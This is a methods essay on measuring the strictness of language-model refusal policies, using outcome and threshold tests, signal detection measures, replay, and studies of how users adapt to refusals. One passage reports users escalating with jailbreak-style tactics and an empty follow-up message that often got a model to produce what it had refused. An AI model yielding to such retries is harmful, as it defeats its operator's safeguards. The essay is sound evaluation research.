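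Extra constraints can help if they are true. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, studied police stops in New York around dusk. Fitting the standard test separately to daylight and darkness produced very different risk distributions for the same groups, although people are unlikely to change what they carry at sunset. Their version makes both periods share one distribution and requires thresholds to be no higher in darkness. In simulations, it detected more of the true bias but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulated data satisfied both constraints, which favoured the new version. An analyst could similarly assume one risk distribution for the days just before and after a change in refusal policy.

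Gaebler and Goel's test does not estimate thresholds. If two deployments share a threshold, the one receiving riskier requests should refuse more often, and a larger share of the requests it refuses should prove harmful. So if a deployment refuses more often but a smaller share of its refused requests prove harmful, it must have the lower threshold. This holds if, as risk increases, the odds that a request came from one deployment rather than the other only rise or only fall. The red and blue drivers can violate this condition, because the blue drivers' risks can be spread widely enough to make them more common at both the lowest and highest risks.

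The test is inconclusive for A and B, because B refuses more often and a larger share of the requests it refuses are harmful. It works for A and C, where C has B's policy and A's request mix. A refuses 1.05% of requests, and 53% of those are harmful. C refuses 0.77%, and 63% of those are harmful, so A has the lower threshold. The test is most likely to give an answer when the request mixes are similar, which is also when crude refusal rates are least misleading.

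### How refusals differ from searches

Unlike a search, which either finds contraband or doesn't, a refusal has no outcome to check, because the user never received the answer and nobody can observe what they would have done with it. A reviewer has to judge whether the request was harmful, often knowing no more about the user than the system did. A harmful share of 45% therefore means only that the reviewer agreed with 45% of the refusals. If A's reviewers define harm more broadly than B's, A's refusals will seem better justified, so the same reviewers should judge both samples without knowing which deployment each request came from.

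Police don't learn what unsearched drivers were carrying, but reviewers can read answered requests as well as refused ones. An observer with access to both can estimate the risks directly, or compare refusal rates within each stratum, without assuming that risk follows a beta distribution. The threshold test is therefore mainly useful when the operator discloses only refused requests and totals.

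A single threshold also makes little sense when harms differ in severity. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), a paper from Facebook, derives the best threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly allowing something is c times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the threshold that minimises the total harm from errors is 1 / (1 + c). An operator that considers a harmful answer four times as bad as a mistaken refusal should refuse when the risk is above 20%. If the ratio is 99 for biological weapons, it should refuse requests on that subject when the risk is above 1%.

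Most requests refused under a 1% threshold could be harmless, so a deployment popular with biologists might do badly on the outcome test even if its operator applied the same threshold as other operators in each subject. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2024) shows more generally that outcome tests are logically invalid under a flexible model of decisions, in which the link between outcomes and decisions is looser than the tests assume. Refusal policies probably fit the flexible model better, since operators also care about legal liability and bad publicity.

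### Policies that rank risks differently

If two policies apply thresholds to the same ranking of requests, the stricter one refuses everything the more lenient one refuses, and more. A replay should find no requests that only the lenient policy refuses, except by chance.

Real models break this rule. On the mental health benchmark *HealthBench-Psych*, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 consistently refused entirely different requests. Two thresholds on the same ranking could not produce this result, so a higher or lower version of Opus 5's threshold can't explain why Fable 5 refused questions about neurodegeneration.

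The observer can estimate a separate threshold for each topic, since the rankings may agree better within a topic. The observer can also check a policy's ranking against the reviewers'. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* explains that comparing cases at the decision-maker's point of indifference can show that the decision-maker does not rank people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. Suppose reviewers judged 40% of the biology requests at a system's refusal threshold harmful, but only 5% of the chemistry requests there. Either the system ranks the two subjects differently from the reviewers, or its operator considers chemical harms much worse.

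### Reviewing requests near the boundary

Infra-marginality arises from averaging over requests far above the threshold, so one solution is to review only requests close to it. Bakalar and colleagues do this for software that removes bullying posts. They take posts with scores on either side of the removal cut-off and fit a line relating the score to whether a post broke the rules, giving more weight to posts nearer the cut-off. The line's value at the cut-off estimates the share of violations there. A plain average would be too low, because harmless posts are so common that most of the sample would come from below the cut-off.

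An operator could estimate a refusal filter's threshold by having reviewers judge requests at the cut-off. If two deployments both refused requests with a true risk above 0.3, reviewers would find that about 30% of the requests at each deployment's cut-off were harmful, however risky the other refused requests were. As with regression discontinuity, the operator needs the scores of both refused and answered requests.

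A model's own refusals have no score attached, and Lee, Pai and Vohra note that marginal cases can be hard to identify in practice. One option is to send requests of graded risk and find the level at which the model refuses half of them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses a similar crossing point to measure when language models decide to act. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) provides a template for the requests. Its 300 requests cover ten topics and five levels of harm, with twice as many at the borderline level, where refusal is least certain, as at any other.

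An even simpler method is replay, which sends both systems the same requests so that the risk distributions are identical. If the systems also rank risks alike, the one that refuses more has the lower threshold. Reviewers can then check the requests that only one system refuses. If the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5, the requests that only the first system refuses have risks between those values, and reviewers should find 30% to 50% of them harmful. If they find 80% harmful, the second system is failing to detect harmful requests that the first one catches, and a higher threshold doesn't explain the gap. This check should use only disagreements that persist when the observer repeats the requests.

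### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

Nobody seems to have published an outcome test or a threshold test of language models' refusals. In content moderation, *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) reports an informal check similar to the outcome test. One researcher checked 48 removed posts and comments from throwaway accounts against the rules, along with 48 from each of three comparison groups, and concluded that moderators treated throwaway and identified accounts alike. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

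The closest work on refusals uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgments. It assumes that each request produces a signal of harmfulness and that the system refuses when the signal passes a cut-off. The signals from harmless and harmful requests follow two overlapping bell curves. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

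d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The number d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means a stricter policy. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that a single refusal rate confounds the two.

In the running example, A refuses 90% of prohibited requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones, which gives a d′ of 4.37 and a c of 0.90. B refuses 85% and 0.05%, which gives a d′ of 4.33 and a c of 1.13. B therefore separates the two kinds of request about as well as A, but has a higher threshold for refusing.

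*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports both numbers for 13 models under 24 types of system prompt. The models differed greatly in both. Changing the prompt mostly affected c, which was lower in all 13 models when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. Two deployments of the same model can therefore have different thresholds just because their system prompts differ. The evidence is weaker for the three most advanced models, which received at most 30 requests each. A human rater agreed with the automated labels on only 72 of 105 responses from these models.

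Both numbers depend on the requests used. The same system will have a lower d′ on a test whose harmless requests sound more dangerous, so both systems should receive the same requests. The theory also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) proves that when the widths differ, a stronger signal doesn't always mean a higher risk, so a cut-off on the signal is not a threshold on risk.

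Even with equal widths, the risk at the cut-off depends on the request mix. Bakalar and colleagues, who use the theory to study human moderators, give a formula for converting the cut-off into a risk threshold. Applied to A's system and counting only ordinary and prohibited requests, it gives a threshold of about 21% on A's mix and 54% on B's. The figures differ because an equally suspicious signal is more likely to come from a harmful request where harmful requests are more common.

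For the same reason, two deployments with the same filter and cut-off can have different harmful shares at that cut-off. The harmful share helps an operator decide whether its cut-off suits its own users. To compare strictness, an observer should instead compare c on identical requests.

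## When users change their requests because of refusals

After a refusal, people may retry, reword the request, take it to another model, stop asking about the subject or stop using the deployment. A deployment's policy therefore partly determines its request mix, and some of the mix effect measured in a decomposition may result from the policy.

Suppose three deployments each receive 10,000 first requests, one per user, and refuse 100 of them. They differ only in what the refused users do next.

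| After a refusal, each user | Requests | Refusals | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing more | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% |
| Retries twice and gets two more refusals | 10,200 | 300 | 2.94% |
| Accepts a harmless alternative that the system offered | 10,100 | 100 | 0.99% |

All three deployments refuse 1% of first attempts, but retries almost triple the second deployment's crude refusal rate. If the observer sorted requests by exact text, each text would have the same refusal probability in every deployment, and the whole gap of 1.94 percentage points would count as a mix effect. This would correctly attribute none of the gap to strictness, but it would not show that the second deployment attracts riskier users.

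Broader strata may not remove the effect of retries. Suppose 500 of the first requests are borderline, and the system refuses 100 of them, all of a kind it always refuses. If users retry each of those 100 twice, the borderline stratum grows to 700 requests and 300 refusals, so its refusal rate rises from 20% to 43%. Standardising by stratum would then make the policy look more than twice as strict on borderline requests as it is.

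If each attempt instead has an independent 20% chance of refusal, retries leave the stratum's refusal rate at 20% and only increase its share of the mix. The larger share can change the crude rate a lot. If A's users all retried each refused request until A answered it, a borderline request would take 1.25 attempts on average and a prohibited one would take 10. A's crude rate would rise from 1.05% to 4.96%, even though the refusal probability within each stratum stayed the same.

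### Strictness and the total effect of a policy

The policy effect is the difference in refusal rates between two policies on the same requests. The total effect is the difference after users have adapted to each policy. Suppose A's operator tightens its policy so that the system refuses 60% of borderline requests instead of 20%, and some users stop sending them in response. The table gives the results in percentage points, apart from the new crude rate.

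| Borderline requests that users stop sending | New crude rate | Policy effect on the old requests | Effect of the changed mix | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05% | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Half | 1.31% | +1.00 | −0.73 | +0.27 |
| 90% | 0.71% | +1.00 | −1.33 | −0.33 |

If more than about 68% of the borderline requests disappear, the stricter policy produces a lower crude rate than the old one.

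Someone asking whether A's rules became stricter needs the policy effect, which is one point in every row. An operator forecasting how many refusals its users will see next year needs the total effect. Adjusting for the new mix would mislead that operator, because the change in mix is part of the new policy's effect.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) formalizes this distinction and expresses the total effect as the sum of the same two parts. Benchmarks and replays estimate the effect on a common set of requests, while a live experiment that randomly assigns users to models estimates the effect on the requests each model leads users to make. Larger samples don't make the two estimates converge, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

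The two can rank models differently. In Li's invented example, two models write emails for 100 users each. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's first drafts are often excellent, so most of its users ask for something difficult next, while most of the old model's users make another routine request. In the second round, the new model succeeds 72% of the time and the old one 83%, although the new model is at least as good at both tasks.

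Leniency could have the same effect on refusals if users who get answers go on to ask riskier questions. Li shows that both comparisons favour the same model if the effect on common requests is at least as large as the product of two quantities. The first is the share of requests that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other, and the second is the range of the new model's scores across types.

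Refusals rarely meet this condition by a wide margin, because refusal probabilities vary so much. If A's operator switched to B's system, the refusal rate on A's existing requests would fall by 0.27 percentage points. B's refusal probabilities range from 0.05% to 85%, so the condition fails if more than 0.32% of requests change type. If one request in 310 changed from ordinary to prohibited because users noticed the new leniency, A's refusal rate would not fall.

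Past refusals can also distort the measured policy effect, since the requests used to measure it may come from users who have learned what not to ask. In the last row of the table, borderline requests make up only 0.26% of the remaining mix. If that mix were replayed through the old and new policies, the refusal rates would differ by 0.10 points, a tenth of the difference on the original requests. Requests from before the change, or from a more lenient deployment, would include more of the cases that the two policies treat differently.

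### What people do after a refusal

The best evidence on how much users adapt to refusals comes from the RAW study, in which Kireyev examined whether a refusal makes people less likely to continue a conversation. People who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the response, so a simple comparison of refused and answered users would be misleading. For the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely than answered users to send another message, but only about 3 points less likely after adjustment for their prompts.

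Models' answers to nearly identical prompts vary randomly, so chance partly decides which users get a refusal. The adjustment relies on this randomness. In one case, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Kireyev compared what users did next, using doubly robust estimation to adjust for the text of the first message and its risk score.

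The study covers 19 combinations of a model and a pool of conversations, 13 of which gave precise enough estimates. In seven of those 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. When Kireyev replaced the refusal labels with a second judge's, all seven estimates stayed negative, though one was no longer statistically significant.

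These estimates are causal only if nothing outside the recorded text and score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A jailbreak marker that the embedding missed could affect both, since people who write jailbreaks may also be unusually persistent. The method also needs both refusals and answers for each kind of prompt (overlap), and it assumes that one conversation doesn't affect another.

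The last assumption is doubtful when people retry. In the three largest WildChat pools, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs consisted of two conversations from the same IP address. Some users who seemed to give up may have pasted the same prompt into a new conversation, which would count as leaving the first one. Kireyev notes that the study measures whether people continue a conversation, not whether they abandon the service. This distinction matters for the request mix because a user who starts again sends the same risky request twice, while one who leaves sends no more.

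Very strict models are the hardest to study this way, even though their policies are likely to have changed the request mix the most. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its pool, and nearly half of those in the pool had an estimated chance of refusal above 90%. This left too few answers to similar prompts for a useful comparison. The estimated effect was −24.5 points, but the 95% interval ran from −36.1 to −12.9, which was too wide for inclusion among the 13.

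In one pool, risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, a refusal seemed to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal in this pool, 78% retried or escalated the refused request, the same share as across all 13 combinations. After an answer, 89% of follow-ups repeated, refined or escalated the original request, since refining a request is a normal way to use a chatbot.

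These users do differ on two other measures. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of their non-empty messages after a refusal, against 4.6% after an answer. Of all their follow-ups to refusals, 41% were empty messages, compared with at most 5.5% in any other combination. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had refused. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the positive estimate shrank to 1.9 points, and the true value could easily be zero.

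Different populations can also react differently to the same policy. With one fixed version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced a conversation's chance of continuing by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a pool enriched with risky messages. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

People's reactions to refusals may also depend on how often they meet them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 responses that included no, few or many refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Explaining a refusal improved satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. The experiment measured how people rated refusals made for lack of reliable information, so it is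 only indirect evidence about safety refusals. Still, it is a reason to doubt that reactions measured under a lenient policy would be the same under a strict one.

### Separating a better model from better prompts

An experiment with image generators shows how to measure adaptation directly. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts. The final sample had 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

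The researchers then replayed the prompts from the first two groups through both models. Because they had assigned people at random, any systematic difference between the groups' prompts was a response to the model. The table gives the average similarity to the target image, relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
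| Prompts from DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

DALL-E 3 users got closer to the target than users of the older model by 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of this gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to adapted prompting, since DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average.

The even split depends on the order of the steps. On the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, changing the model improves similarity by 0.0144, which is 88% of the total. The adapted prompts improve it by only 0.0020 on the old model, which could make little use of the detail in longer prompts. As with refusals, the size of the model's effect depends on whose requests the observer uses.

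How much adaptation matters also varies by task. In the journal version, Jahani and colleagues (2026) add a second experiment in which people designed a logo with no target to copy. The two experiments together included 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts. Adapted prompting accounted for about 7% of the improvement in logos.

Neither figure should be applied to refusals. The experiments measured image quality, and the first excluded prompts that triggered a safety filter. A refusal also gives users a stronger reason to change a prompt than a mediocre image does. A refusal study could use the same design, randomly assigning users to policies and then replaying both groups' requests under each policy. This would give all four cells of the comparison, and any difference between the two request mixes would be caused by the policies.

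### How quickly habits change

Studies of chatbot users suggest that most people's habits are fairly stable. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals' habits changed little. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones.

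A new model can disturb users' prompting habits. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settled on ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions. But when 246 of these users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first GPT-4 prompts differed more from their last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last GPT-3.5 prompts differed from one another. The new model may not account for all of this difference, because the users chose when to switch and their prompts could also have changed with time.

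Both studies looked at general habits, so someone who rarely changes how they phrase requests might still reword one after a refusal. WildChat users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resemble Copilot's most active users, and Kireyev warns against applying the RAW estimates to consumer products.

### Measuring strictness when users adapt

The simplest remedy is to count only first attempts. The observer groups near-identical requests from the same user, including those in separate conversations, and keeps the earliest. The observer has to remove repeats that followed answers as well as those that followed refusals. If 990 of the 9,900 answered users in the opening example asked for another version and got one, removing only the repeats that followed refusals would give a rate of 0.92% instead of 1%. Counting first attempts doesn't measure how strictly a system treats reworded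 requests, so the observer should test that separately by sending the same rewordings to both systems.

Analysing by user also limits the influence of people who retry many times. The observer can calculate the share of each user's requests that were refused and then average those shares, so that someone who retries fifty times counts once. Because light users get as much weight as heavy ones, the result describes the average user's experience instead of the average request.

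Margins of error should treat users as the independent units, too. In the GPT-3.5-turbo pool, treating every conversation as independent gave an interval of 6.0 to 10.3 points, but allowing for repeated users widened it to between −5.9 and 22.2. The wider interval includes zero, so it is not firm evidence that refusals keep people talking. Recruiting more users is usually better than following the same ones for longer. In a simplified model by Li, extra turns make an estimate more precise if the feedback between user and system is weak, but less precise if it is strong.

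New users have not yet experienced a deployment's refusals, so their first requests are less likely to reflect its policy. The observer should compare users who joined each deployment in the same weeks, since later arrivals may differ from earlier ones. Even new users may have chosen a deployment for its reputation, or come to it after a refusal elsewhere.

This kind of migration makes one deployment's refusal rate depend on another's policy. Suppose A handles a million requests for every 100,000 of B's, and users take a quarter of A's refused requests to B. That would add about 2,600 requests to B's log, of which B would refuse about 42%. B's crude rate would rise from 2.71% to about 3.7%, even though B's policy and original users had not changed.

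When an operator changes its policy, comparing short windows just before and after the change gives users less time to learn what the new system refuses. It also limits the ordinary drift in requests, which became longer and more structured over time in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). Analysts of online experiments often discard the first days of data because users are still reacting to the change. To compare strictness, they should instead use those first days, when the two groups' requests are most alike. Users can retry a refused request within seconds, so even a one-day window should count only first attempts.

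Randomly assigning users to policies can measure both strictness and the change in what users request. Randomly assigning individual messages can measure only strictness, because both policies would then receive the same mix of requests. If A's operator tested the tighter policy on a random group of users, and half of that group's borderline requests eventually disappeared, the refusal rates under the two policies would differ by 1.00 points for the first requests and by 0.27 points for later ones.
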